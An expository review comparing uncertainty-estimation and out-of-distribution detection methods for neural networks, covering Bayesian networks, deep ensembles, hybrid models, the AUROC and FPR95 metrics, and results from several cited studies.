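# Uncertainty and out-of-distribution methods for neural networks, compared by the distribution they model

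## What could an uncertainty method model, and how are such methods judged?

Uncertainty estimation for neural networks attaches to each prediction a measure of how far to trust it. Out-of-distribution detection aims to decide whether a new input to a trained network comes from the distribution that produced the training data (in-distribution, or ID) or from another one (out-of-distribution, or OOD). The two tasks are related because researchers often take high uncertainty as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. Most of the practical interest comes from settings where a mistake made without warning is harmful. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Deep Learning* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a diagnostic system that should refer a doubtful case to a doctor and a car that should warn its driver to take over in bad weather.

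A classifier takes an input x, such as an image, and assigns it a label y from a fixed list. Its behaviour depends on its weights θ, the numbers that training adjusts to fit a set of labelled examples D. The network computes a series of intermediate vectors, and the activations in its next-to-last layer are its features, h. A final layer turns h into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. With two classes, cat and dog, and logits of 5 and 1, softmax gives about 0.98 for cat and 0.02 for dog.

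Now suppose this classifier is given an image of an airplane, an example from *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025). The two softmax probabilities must still add up to one. If some feature that separates cats from dogs also responds to the airplane, the logits may again be 5 and 1, which gives 98% cat. The probabilities also don't show how large the logits were, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. Logits of 105 and 101 would give the same result.

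Even an ideal classifier can be confident about an image unlike any ordinary cat or dog picture. If cats and dogs are equally common, Bayes' rule gives p(cat|x) as p(x|cat) divided by the sum of p(x|cat) and p(x|dog). Suppose an ordinary cat picture has density 1 among cat pictures, while an odd image has density 10⁻¹⁰ among cat pictures and 10⁻¹² among dog pictures. The classifier still gives the odd image a 0.99 probability of being a cat, because the division removes p(x), the only quantity that measured how common such an image is.

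*Deep Hybrid Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao and Zhang, 2022) makes the same point about training. For each x, the conditional distribution p(y|x) sums to one over the labels, but nothing ties its value at one input to its value at another. A joint density p(x, y) must integrate to one over all inputs and labels, so training that raises it on the examples in D must lower it somewhere else, though not necessarily at every unfamiliar input.

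Softening the probabilities does not solve this problem. He et al. attribute much of classifiers' overconfidence to softmax, which pushes probabilities towards zero or one. They describe a common remedy called temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant T before the softmax. With T = 4, the cat's 98% becomes 73%, and so does the airplane's, because the two have the same logits. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) treats calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy, separately from detecting unfamiliar inputs, because a network that is well calibrated on ID data can stay confidently wrong once the data shift.

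### Kinds of uncertainty and kinds of shift

A classifier may give cat and dog similar probabilities for different reasons. The photograph may be so blurred that no one could tell which animal it shows. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which more training data can't reduce. Or the animal may belong to a breed with only six pictures in D, so that many settings of the weights fit the data about equally well but give different predictions for this photograph. This is epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty about which model is right, and more data can reduce it. The airplane is a case of distributional uncertainty, which is uncertainty about whether the input comes from the training distribution at all, and it doesn't fit either of the other two descriptions well.

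Researchers disagree about how to classify distributional uncertainty. Cao and Zhang treat it as epistemic, alongside uncertainty about the weights. He and colleagues list it as one of three sources of model uncertainty, with the choice of network architecture and the fitting of the weights, and acknowledge that the three overlap. Gillis and Trappenberg warn against taking even the basic split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty too literally, since the same variability can count as either, depending on the model and the measurements it uses. For example, two bird species that differ only in colour are irreducibly ambiguous to a black-and-white camera, but a colour camera removes the ambiguity.

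*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) defines semantic and covariate shift through the distributions of labels and inputs. Semantic shift changes the label distribution P(Y), typically by adding classes absent from training, and the inputs change too, as when a car whose training data came from city streets encounters a kangaroo. Covariate shift changes only P(X), so the classes are familiar but look different, as other cars do under new lighting or weather. The difference affects what a system should do, because every label the network can choose is wrong under semantic shift, while a correct one still exists under covariate shift and it may be better for the network to find it than to raise an alarm.

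Researchers further divide OOD test data by difficulty into near-OOD data, which closely resemble the training data, and far-OOD data, which clearly differ from them. Li, Lu and colleagues point out that an outlier may also come from a sparse region of the training distribution, without any shift, like one hairless cat among ten thousand furry ones.

Whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) can depend on the labels. In a toy example from Cao and Zhang, a few training pictures can be labelled by either number or colour. Two test pictures are in-distribution (ID) under the labels "1", "2" and "3" but OOD under the labels "red" and "blue". The labels don't change where the pictures come from, but they determine which differences count. A numeral in an unseen colour is a covariate shift for a classifier of numerals and a semantic shift for a classifier of colours. A density over pictures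 alone cannot determine which applies.

### The factorization of Cao and Zhang

To keep these kinds of uncertainty apart in a single formula, Cao and Zhang start from the joint distribution of everything unknown about a new case: its label, its input and the weights of the model, given the training data. The chain rule of probability splits any such distribution into three:

p(y, x, θ|D) = p(y|x, θ, D) p(x|θ, D) p(θ|D)

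Two simplifications follow. Once the weights are fixed, the training data add nothing further to the prediction of a label, so D drops out of the first factor. And if x is independent of θ, then θ drops out of the second. What remains is

p(y, x, θ|D) = p(y|x, θ) p(x|D) p(θ|D)

The first factor expresses aleatoric uncertainty, the spread of labels at a given input. The second expresses distributional uncertainty, how likely an input like x is given the training data. The third is the posterior distribution over weights given the training data, which narrows to a single point as the data grow without limit.

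To make a prediction for a new input x*, a Bayesian averages over the weights and obtains p(x*|D) ∫ p(y|x*, θ) p(θ|D) dθ. The integral is the posterior predictive, the average of the network's outputs over the posterior. With a single trained network with weights θ̂, the formula becomes p(x*|D) p(y|x*, θ̂). (The paper prints the labels "data" and "distributional" under the wrong factors of this last formula; the definitions above are the consistent ones.) In both formulas, p(x*|D) does not depend on the weights. An ordinary classifier supplies only p(y|x*, θ), and a Bayesian neural network adds p(θ|D). On this view, neither has a term for how familiar the input is, so Cao and Zhang argue for models of the joint distribution.

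The weakest assumption is that x is independent of θ. Cao and Zhang argue that the weights come from D, while a test input may come from a distribution unrelated to D, so the input is unrelated to the weights. Taken literally, this argument also makes x independent of D. Then p(x|D) = p(x), and the factor that should express how likely x is given the training data no longer depends on that data.

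A more practical strain appears as soon as one builds such a model, because somebody has to learn the density of x too. The *Deep Hybrid Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection Supplementary Material* acknowledges that a hybrid model generally represents p(x|D) by p(x|θ₂), with θ₂ a part of θ, and leaves the remaining part θ₁ for the labels. The density of x then depends on θ by construction, and the chain rule gives

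p(y, x, θ|D) = p(y|x, θ₁) p(x|θ₂) p(θ₁, θ₂|D)

Averaging this over the weights gives a product of an input part and a label part if θ₁ and θ₂ are independent under the posterior. They can hardly be independent in the network that Cao and Zhang propose, since both parts share one feature extractor. The problem is slight for a single trained network, which uses fixed values for both sets of weights and so requires no averaging. However, the three kinds of uncertainty are not fully separate. Uncertainty about θ₂ belongs to the third factor but is also uncertainty about the second, so a low density may mean either a strange input or a badly fitted density model. The factorization is still useful for describing what a method could model, but it is less convincing as a theorem about how uncertainty divides.

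Cao and Zhang contrast their approach with that of Malinin and Gales (2018), who factorized only the prediction, p(y|x, D), and added a variable μ, the vector of class probabilities. The three factors are p(y|μ) for aleatoric uncertainty, p(μ|x, θ) for distributional uncertainty and p(θ|D) for the weights. In their supplement, Cao and Zhang object that this forces μ into the design of the model, and that p(μ|x, θ) involves no comparison between x and the training data. Both objections are fair. Malinin and Gales's networks learn to spread out p(μ|x, θ) on unfamiliar inputs because their training includes examples of OOD data, so the comparison comes from those examples and depends on their quality. A further objection, that p(y|μ) cannot reflect how noise varies from one input to another, is weaker because μ itself varies with x.

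### What each method puts a distribution over

The table below sorts the main methods by what they place a distribution over. An OOD score is a single number computed for each input and compared with a threshold. The table includes deep ensembles, which are groups of networks trained separately from different random starting points, because Bayesian methods are usually compared with them.

| Method | What has a distribution | Score | Retraining of the classifier |
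|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian neural network | Weights, through an approximate posterior | Entropy of the posterior predictive, or disagreement between sampled networks | Usually; not with a Laplace approximation around trained weights |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Weights, through random switching-off of units | Entropy or variance over repeated passes | No, if the network already has dropout layers |
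| Deep ensemble | No explicit distribution; several trained networks stand in for samples of the weights | Entropy of the averaged prediction, or disagreement | Yes, once per member |
| Generative model, such as a normalizing flow | Inputs | Log-density of the input, log p(x) | No, but a second model needs training |
| Hybrid model | Inputs and labels together | p(x), or p(y\|x) times p(x) | Yes |
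| Mahalanobis distance | Features, one Gaussian per class | Distance to the nearest class mean, with the sign reversed | No; one fits means and covariances to stored features |
| Maximum softmax probability | Nothing new | Largest class probability | No |
| ODIN | Nothing new | Largest class probability after rescaling the logits and slightly altering the input | No; two constants need tuning |
| Energy | Nothing new | Free energy, computed from all the logits | No |

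The last four rows are post-hoc methods, which work on an already trained classifier. Three of them compute a score from the classifier's outputs, so they use the first factor, p(y|x, θ), or the logits behind it. Mahalanobis distance is closer to the middle factor, but it uses a density over the features h instead of the inputs x. A density over h can't replace one over x if the network maps dissimilar inputs to nearly the same features, a failure known as feature collapse.

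ODIN divides the logits by a temperature, perturbs the input slightly and takes the largest resulting softmax probability. It doesn't model the features, although writers often list it beside detectors that do. Cao and Zhang, for example, mention it together with Mahalanobis distance because both rely on OOD examples to tune their constants. Li, Kang and colleagues correctly classify it as a logit-based method, but they also call it training-based, while Gillis and Trappenberg call it training-free. "Training-free" fits better because the classifier's weights don't change, though somebody still has to choose the temperature and the size of the perturbation.

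### Other ways of sorting the same methods

Gillis and Trappenberg classify methods along two axes. The first is how a method generates its predictions, which can be from separately parameterized networks, from random samples from a posterior, or from a formula that gives the predictive distribution in a single pass. The second is how much of the network takes part, ranging from a single deterministic network, through a shared network with several or uncertain last layers, to the full network. Deep ensembles use separately parameterized networks and cover the full network, while Monte Carlo dropout samples over the full network. A Laplace approximation restricted to the last layer can count as either a sampling or a formula method, depending on how one uses it.

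This arrangement predicts well how much compute a method needs. An ensemble of M networks, commonly five, multiplies the compute for both training and prediction by M. Monte Carlo dropout trains once but needs one pass per sample at prediction time. Variational inference, a common way of approximating a posterior, roughly doubles the training compute and also needs repeated passes. The arrangement also separates the method that produces a set of predictions from the measure that summarizes them, so the same ensemble can yield an entropy, a variance or a measure of disagreement. It is less useful for separating methods by the distribution they model, which is the distinction that matters for unfamiliar inputs. A network that outputs a distribution over class probabilities shares a cell of the grid with a network that has a density fitted to its features, because both need a single pass, and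 generative models of the inputs have no cell.

He et al. sort methods by the source of uncertainty they capture: the model, the data, or both. They put Bayesian networks, ensembles and networks designed to preserve distances between inputs under model uncertainty, and deep generative models under data uncertainty. This is consistent with the table above because their generative models learn p(y|x) for complicated outputs, such as a tumour outline on which radiologists disagree. The normalizing flow in the table uses similar machinery to learn p(x).

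The disagreement over distribution shift affects which methods are considered suitable for detecting OOD inputs. He and colleagues count shift as model uncertainty, so they consider Bayesian networks, ensembles and distance-based methods well suited to the task. Cao and Zhang treat shift as a separate factor and conclude that no conditional model p(y|x, θ) detects OOD inputs well without additional techniques. Uncertainty about the weights shrinks as ID data accumulate and vanishes in the limit, but a classifier trained on cats and dogs can still be given a picture of an airplane, however much ID data it has seen. Distributional uncertainty should therefore be classified separately, even if disagreement between networks sometimes tracks it.

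### AUROC and FPR95

Whatever score a method uses, the last step is to apply a threshold that separates the inputs to accept as ID from those to flag. The right threshold depends on how harmful missed OOD inputs are compared with false alarms, so researchers prefer measures that don't depend on a particular threshold. The most common is AUROC, the probability that a random ID input gets a more ID-like score than a random OOD input. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

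Suppose higher scores mean "more ID-like", and three ID inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 while two OOD inputs score 0.7 and 0.3. There are six pairs of one ID and one OOD input. The ID inputs at 0.9 and 0.8 each outscore both OOD inputs, which gives four correctly ordered pairs. The ID input at 0.6 outscores the OOD input at 0.3 but not the one at 0.7, which gives a fifth. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half a correctly ordered pair. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold is lowered, and the area under it equals the fraction of correctly ordered pairs.

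AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Replacing every score by its logarithm or its cube leaves the AUROC unchanged, so a high AUROC does not show whether the scores are meaningful as probabilities.

FPR95 sets the threshold so that 95% of ID inputs pass and measures the share of OOD inputs that also pass, so lower is better. ID is the positive class, so an accepted OOD input counts as a false positive. With only three ID inputs in the example, reaching 95% requires accepting all three, which lowers the threshold to 0.6. The OOD input at 0.7 passes and the one at 0.3 does not, so the FPR95 is 50%.

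A method can do well on AUROC and badly on FPR95. If 90 of 100 ID inputs score above every OOD input and the other 10 score below every OOD input, the AUROC is 0.90. But to accept 95 of the 100 ID inputs, the threshold must fall below all the OOD scores, so the FPR95 is 100%. A small group of difficult ID inputs, such as photographs that contain several objects, can have a similar effect. Li, Lu and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found an average FPR95 of over 60% for scores based on logits.

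Neither number depends on how common OOD inputs are in use. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 inputs are OOD and that a detector has an FPR95 of 60%. It flags about 50 of the 990 ID inputs and 4 of the 10 OOD ones, so more than nine in ten alarms are false. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, does depend on the proportions of ID and OOD inputs in the test set. Cao and Zhang state in their supplement that an uninformative detector scores 0.5 on both AUROC and AUPR, but for AUPR this is true only when the test set has equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs.

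Readers also have to check which two groups an AUROC compares. He and colleagues describe one that measures how well uncertainty separates a network's correct predictions from its wrong ones. A good score for that purpose should flag a blurred photograph that could be a cat or a dog, since the network may well get it wrong, but a good OOD detector should not flag it.

An AUROC is also specific to the pair of datasets being compared. Cao and Zhang trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used its largest logit as the score. The AUROC of this score was 0.923 against SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and 0.868 against CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those of CIFAR-10 but show other classes.

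## What does a Bayesian neural network's posterior say about an unfamiliar input?

Ordinary training ends with one setting of a network's weights, even when many other settings fit the training data about equally well. A Bayesian neural network keeps all the settings and gives each a probability. Its designer first chooses a prior, p(θ), a distribution over the weights that usually takes the form of a Gaussian centred on zero. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the training data to give the posterior:

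p(θ|D) = p(D|θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The likelihood, p(D|θ), is the product of the probabilities, p(yᵢ|xᵢ, θ), that a network with weights θ gives to the observed training labels. The denominator, p(D), is the average likelihood under the prior, and dividing by it makes the posterior integrate to one. A setting of the weights therefore gains probability only if it predicts the training labels well.

In practice, one computes the posterior predictive for a new input x* by averaging over M sampled settings of the weights:

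p(y|x*, D) = ∫ p(y|x*, θ) p(θ|D) dθ ≈ (1/M) Σₘ p(y|x*, θₘ)

If three sampled networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.98, 0.90 and 0.40, the posterior predictive probability of "cat" is 0.76.

The θ with the highest posterior density is called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) setting. With a Gaussian prior, finding it means minimizing the usual classification loss plus a penalty on the squared weights. Most practitioners already use this penalty, called weight decay, so a conventionally trained network sits near a peak of the posterior. The Bayesian treatment also accounts for the spread around that peak and for the other peaks.

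### Approximating the posterior

Nobody can compute p(D) for a realistic network, because it is an integral over millions of weights. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) describes two ways to avoid computing it, sampling and optimization. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods produce a sequence of samples, each depending only on the one before, and the distribution of the samples approaches the posterior as the sequence grows. These methods need only a function proportional to the posterior, so they don't require p(D).

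Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a method of this kind, treats the current weights as the position of a particle on a landscape whose valleys are where the posterior is high. It gives the particle a random push, uses the gradient to follow its path in many small steps, then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for the error from the finite step size. As this process repeats, the distribution of the samples converges to the exact posterior, but every small step requires a gradient over the whole training set.

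Variational inference replaces sampling with optimization. One picks a simple family of distributions q(θ), most often the mean-field Gaussian, which gives each weight its own mean and variance and ignores correlations between weights. Training then adjusts the means and variances to maximize

E_q[log p(D|θ)] − KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ))

Here E_q is an average over weights drawn from q, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The first term rewards fitting the labels, and the second penalizes q for moving away from the prior. The q that maximizes this expression is the member of the family with the smallest KL divergence from the true posterior.

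The Laplace approximation takes a trained network and centers a Gaussian on its MAP weights, with a width set by the curvature of the log posterior there. For a single weight, if the negative log posterior has a second derivative of 4 at its minimum, the Gaussian has variance 1/4 and standard deviation 0.5. A flatter minimum gives a wider Gaussian. The full matrix of second derivatives is too large for most networks, so practitioners keep only its diagonal or restrict the method to the last layer.

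Both Gaussian approximations describe the posterior around one peak, but a large network's posterior has many peaks. Gillis and Trappenberg cite this as the leading explanation for why variational networks do worse than deep ensembles in most comparisons. They make the same criticism of Monte Carlo dropout.

### The dispute over deep ensembles

Deep ensembles are a much simpler way to reach several peaks of the posterior. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained M networks on the same data, each with its own random starting weights and example order, and averaged their probabilities. Training each network on a random resample of the data made results worse, probably because each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

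Deep ensembles were proposed as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks. Bayesian averaging assumes that one setting of the weights is right, and it spreads probability over several settings only while it is unclear which one that is. With enough data, it therefore selects a single model. An ensemble keeps combining its members even with more data, which can help when none of them is right.

Others have since argued that ensembles are Bayesian. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) treats the ensemble as an approximate posterior that puts probability 1/M on each of its M trained networks. The posterior predictive is then exactly the ensemble's average prediction. But this works for any collection of networks, so it doesn't show that the members represent the posterior well. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) objects that the members aren't guaranteed to be samples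 from the posterior, because ensemble training leaves out the calibrated noise that a proper sampler needs. Adding members doesn't fix this, because it only gives a better estimate of how often training ends in each region, which need not match that region's posterior probability. *Deep Ensemble as a Gaussian Process Approximate Posterior* (2022) adds that it is hard to tell in practice whether the approximation is reliable.

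Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, argue that ensembles perform exact Bayesian averaging under a prior learned from the data, which is a mixture of point masses. But such a prior already contains the results of training, so it no longer expresses what anyone believed beforehand. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) takes a more practical approach and replaces each point with a small distribution around the trained weights.

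Comparing a method's predictions with those of a good posterior sample is more informative than asking whether the method is called Bayesian. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on CIFAR-10 and checked how often less compute-intensive methods chose the same class. An ensemble of 50 networks agreed with HMC on 91.5% of test images, and mean-field variational inference agreed on 88.8%. Separate HMC runs agreed with each other on 94.0%. By this measure, ensembles approximate the posterior better than mean-field variational inference, which is generally accepted as Bayesian.

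### Splitting the predictive entropy

Once there are several sampled networks, one needs a number to summarize their predictions. The entropy of a distribution over labels, H[p] = −Σ p log p, is zero when one label has all the probability and largest when all labels are equally likely. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and the maximum for two classes is ln 2, about 0.69. The entropy of the posterior predictive splits into two parts:

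H[p(y|x, D)] = E_{p(θ|D)} H[p(y|x, θ)] + I(y; θ|x, D)

The first part, the expected entropy, is the average entropy of the sampled networks' predictions and is usually interpreted as aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which measures how much one would learn about the weights from seeing the true label. It is large when the sampled networks disagree, so it is used to measure epistemic uncertainty.

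If two sampled networks both give (0.5, 0.5) for cat and dog, their average is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.69 nats. Each network also has an entropy of 0.69 nats, so the mutual information is 0. This is the case of the blurred photograph, for which all plausible networks give the two labels equal probability.

If one network instead gives (0.99, 0.01) and the other (0.01, 0.99), the average is still (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.69 nats. But each network's prediction has an entropy of 0.056 nats, so the mutual information is about 0.64 nats. The posterior predictive is the same in both cases, so we need the individual predictions to tell whether the picture is ambiguous or the networks disagree.

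If both networks assign the airplane a 0.98 probability of being a cat, the predictive entropy is about 0.10 nats and the mutual information is 0. Both values are low, so neither would flag the airplane as unfamiliar. Mutual information can detect unfamiliar inputs only if the plausible networks disagree about them.

### Do plausible networks disagree away from the data?

*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) points out that Bayes' rule alone does not imply that networks sampled from the posterior will make different predictions on unfamiliar inputs. This is an extra assumption. Many people expect the predictions to differ because the training data constrain the networks to make similar predictions on ordinary cats and dogs, but not on airplanes.

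Their counterexample has only two hypotheses, g and h, which give different predictions at every input, and g is true. Suppose, for example, that the two start with equal prior probability, and that g gives each observed training label a probability of 0.9 while h gives it 0.6. After 20 examples, the odds in favour of g are 1.5²⁰ to 1, or about 3,300 to 1. If g then gives the airplane a 0.98 probability of being a cat and h gives it 0.02, they disagree almost as strongly as possible, but h has so little posterior probability left that the mutual information is only about 0.001 nats. The training data contained no airplanes, but it removed almost all the uncertainty about which hypothesis is right, and with it the uncertainty that mutual information measures for the airplane.

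The counterexample shows that a correct posterior can be certain far from the data. It doesn't show that real neural networks behave this way, because they can represent far more than two functions. Whether a network's posterior is certain there depends on which functions remain plausible after training.

More ID data make the problem worse. The log posterior is the log prior plus one log-likelihood term per training example, minus a constant. As data are added, the sum of the likelihood terms grows while the prior stays fixed, so weight settings that predict the training labels even slightly worse than the best settings eventually lose nearly all their probability. For example, if the only unknown is the chance that a certain kind of blurred picture shows a cat, and the prior is flat, six labels split evenly leave a standard deviation of about 0.17 for that chance. Six hundred labels split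 evenly leave 0.02. The next picture's label is as hard to guess as before, but the epistemic uncertainty is almost gone.

In the limit of infinite ID data, the posterior concentrates on the weights that predict ID labels best. If these weights all define the same function everywhere, no epistemic uncertainty remains about airplanes either. If they define functions that agree on cats and dogs but differ on airplanes, some disagreement about airplanes remains with any amount of ID data. The size of this disagreement depends on the prior probability of each of these functions, since the data cannot distinguish them.

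### The prior over functions

Each setting of a network's weights defines a function from inputs to outputs, so a prior over weights implies a prior over functions. The network's architecture shapes the prior over functions as much as the weight prior does. To study the effects of the prior over functions without the errors of approximate inference, D'Angelo and Henning used infinitely wide networks. With suitable Gaussian priors over its weights, such a network is known to become a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. For regression, one can compute the posterior exactly.

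A Gaussian process needs a kernel, k(x, x'), which gives the prior covariance between the function's values at two inputs. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−‖x − x'‖²/2l²), depends only on the distance between the inputs and on a length scale l. The posterior variance at a new input x* then has the form

σ²(x*) = k(x*, x*) − Σᵢ βᵢ(x*) k(x*, xᵢ)

where the coefficients βᵢ depend on the training inputs and on x*. With a single training point and a noise variance of 0.1, the posterior variance is 0.09 at that point, 0.67 at a distance of l and almost exactly 1, the prior value, at a distance of 3l. With many points, the subtracted sum resembles a kernel density estimate, which estimates a density by placing a small bump on each training input. The uncertainty is then roughly a constant minus p(x). For this prior the common hope comes true, and a model of labels doubles as a rough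 model of how familiar an input is.

Common neural networks correspond to other kernels. For ReLU networks, which set negative activations to zero, the first term grows with the squared length of the input vector instead of staying constant. D'Angelo and Henning also found no clear relation between the ReLU kernel and distance. In a two-dimensional example with data from two Gaussian clusters, the posterior standard deviation traced the clusters well under the RBF kernel and less well under the ReLU kernel. HMC on networks of moderate width gave similar results, so infinite width did not cause the difference. In a one-dimensional example, the same network fitted the data well under two weight priors, but its uncertainty away from the data was very different under each.

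They also tried pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with 1,000 training images per pair. With an infinitely wide ReLU network, the most uncertain test digit had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain clothing image from FashionMNIST. This compares only the extremes, so it shows that the two sets' uncertainties overlap but not by how much.

One could choose an architecture whose kernel resembles the RBF kernel, and D'Angelo and Henning show that networks with cosine activations come close. This works in low dimensions, but they expect the link to density estimation to weaken badly as the number of input dimensions grows, and an image has thousands. Using an RBF-like kernel may also reduce accuracy. On periodic data, a kernel that assumes periodicity had about half the test error of the RBF kernel (0.014 against 0.029) because it could extend the pattern. For the same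 reason, its predictions stayed confident far outside the training range. This confidence is justified if the pattern continues, but it can't be used to judge whether an input is familiar.

### Near-exact sampling and its failures under shift

These arguments don't settle how a real image classifier behaves when its posterior is approximated as accurately as a very large amount of computation allows. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues tested this by running HMC on 512 of Google's TPU chips. They trained a 20-layer network on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images and collected 720 samples from three independent chains. Each sample took 70,248 gradient steps, and the whole run used as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training over the data. The chains covered somewhat different regions of weight space, but about 91% of the predicted probabilities showed little difference between chains on a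 standard diagnostic.

HMC was the most accurate on ordinary test images, at 89.6%, compared with 88.5% for the ensemble of 50 networks and 83.4% for a single network. OOD detection improved less. With the largest posterior predictive probability as the score, HMC had an AUROC of 0.857 against CIFAR-100 and 0.881 against SVHN, and the ensemble had 0.853 on both. ODIN scored 0.858 and 0.967, and Mahalanobis distance 0.882 and 0.991. Cao and Zhang's ordinary classifier, with its largest logit as the score, also did better than HMC on both datasets, but their network and training differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. The HMC test used no separate measure of disagreement, so it doesn't show how well mutual information would have worked.

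HMC did surprisingly poorly under covariate shift. Izmailov and colleagues tested the same networks on CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 test images altered by blur, noise and other corruptions that don't change their classes. Averaged over all corruptions and intensities, HMC's accuracy fell to 70.9%, about the same as the single network's 71.0% and well below the ensemble's 77.0%. Under the heaviest pixelation, HMC's accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for a single MAP network.

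Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced the failure to weights that the training data do not constrain. In MNIST, the corner pixels are black, with value zero, in every image. A first-layer weight attached to such a pixel is always multiplied by zero, so it never affects the likelihood, and its posterior equals its prior. Ordinary MAP training instead pushes the weight to zero, where the prior density is highest.

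The difference affects predictions only when a test image has nonzero pixels in its corners. Suppose noise raises 100 of these pixels to 1, and the prior for each weight has standard deviation α. Each first-layer unit in a sampled network then receives an extra random amount with standard deviation 10α, while units in the MAP network receive nothing extra. The same happens whenever some weighted sum of the input values is constant across the training set, which is common in images because neighbouring pixels are similar. An ensemble largely avoids the problem because it averages networks that are close to MAP solutions.

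This is also a case in which more ID data does not reduce epistemic uncertainty, because black corners provide no information about those weights, however many images have them. That could even help an OOD detector, since random contributions that differ between sampled networks should make the networks disagree. But a photograph of a 7 with a bright corner still shows a 7, and the disagreement makes the classifier less accurate. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues proposed a prior that keeps weights small along directions in which the training inputs hardly vary. It made Bayesian networks competitive with ensembles on most of the shifted data, presumably by removing much of that disagreement. This supports D'Angelo and Henning's argument, since changing only the prior changed the networks' behaviour away from the data.

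### Training with OOD examples

If the posterior from ID data isn't reliably uncertain on unfamiliar inputs, one can add examples of such inputs to the training set. In *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2022) suspected that training on such examples was the main reason non-Bayesian detectors had overtaken Bayesian ones. Theory showed that Bayesian averaging limits overconfidence infinitely far from the data, but it gave no guarantee for nearby outliers. The strongest non-Bayesian baseline they considered was Outlier Exposure, which trains a classifier to give equal probabilities to all classes on a collection of OOD images.

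Four methods train on OOD images while staying within Bayes' rule. The simplest adds an extra class, "none of these", and assigns all OOD training images to it. The second keeps the original classes and uses soft labels for all images, with the labels for OOD images spreading probability evenly over the classes. The third uses soft labels only for OOD images and ordinary labels for the rest, which avoids numerical problems with the second. The last treats the Outlier Exposure loss as a likelihood by counting each OOD image once under every class.

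The OOD training images came from a shrunken version of ImageNet, and the test used six other OOD datasets. The table gives the average FPR95 in per cent, where lower is better.

| Method | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 52.4 | 81.0 |
| Laplace approximation | 53.6 | 81.3 |
| Variational inference, last layer only | 36.5 | 77.6 |
| Deep ensemble | 32.3 | 73.3 |
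| Outlier Exposure | 22.8 | 54.0 |
| Variational inference with "none" class | 28.0 | 49.9 |
| Laplace approximation with "none" class | 20.1 | 47.4 |
| Deep ensemble with "none" class | 17.0 | 44.4 |

The Laplace approximation by itself was no better than the single network it started from. With the "none" class, it did better than Outlier Exposure, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by less than one percentage point. So most of the improvement came from the OOD examples. It is harder to tell how much the posterior added, because the main comparison includes no single network with a "none" class.

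The choice of OOD training examples also affects the results. When Kristiadi and colleagues replaced the ImageNet pictures with smooth synthetic noise, the Laplace network with a "none" class had an FPR95 of 26.4% on CIFAR-10 and 64.5% on CIFAR-100. Both figures are better than with no OOD training, but the CIFAR-100 figure is worse than that of Outlier Exposure with the same noise (60.1%). They acknowledge that it is unclear where suitable OOD examples would come from for specialized problems such as medical images.

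### Small training sets

Epistemic uncertainty is largest when data are scarce, so a Bayesian network should help most with OOD detection when the training set is small. Raina and Schmah (2025) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, with 500, 1,000 and 5,000 training images from MNIST and 5,000 from CIFAR-10. They used mean-field variational inference and averaged over 500 sampled networks. For CIFAR-10, they centred the prior on weights from a network trained on ImageNet and compared the result with ordinary fine-tuning from the same weights. Each test used four OOD datasets.

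The cleanest comparison is between the entropy of a single network's softmax probabilities and the entropy of the posterior predictive, because the only difference is that the posterior predictive averages the softmax probabilities over the posterior before the entropy is computed. The table gives AUROC averaged over the four OOD datasets.

| Training set | Softmax entropy, single network | Predictive entropy, Bayesian | Mutual information, Bayesian |
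|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 500 images | 0.468 | 0.858 | 0.867 |
| MNIST, 1,000 images | 0.733 | 0.918 | 0.904 |
| MNIST, 5,000 images | 0.794 | 0.956 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 images | 0.905 | 0.912 | 0.687 |

The Bayesian network's advantage on MNIST is large. Part of it may come from better classification, since with 500 images the Bayesian network classified 92.6% of digits correctly and the ordinary one 84.2%. But with 5,000 images the accuracies were close (97.9% and 97.0%), and an AUROC gap of 0.16 remained. On CIFAR-10, where both networks started from ImageNet weights, the advantage in predictive entropy almost disappeared.

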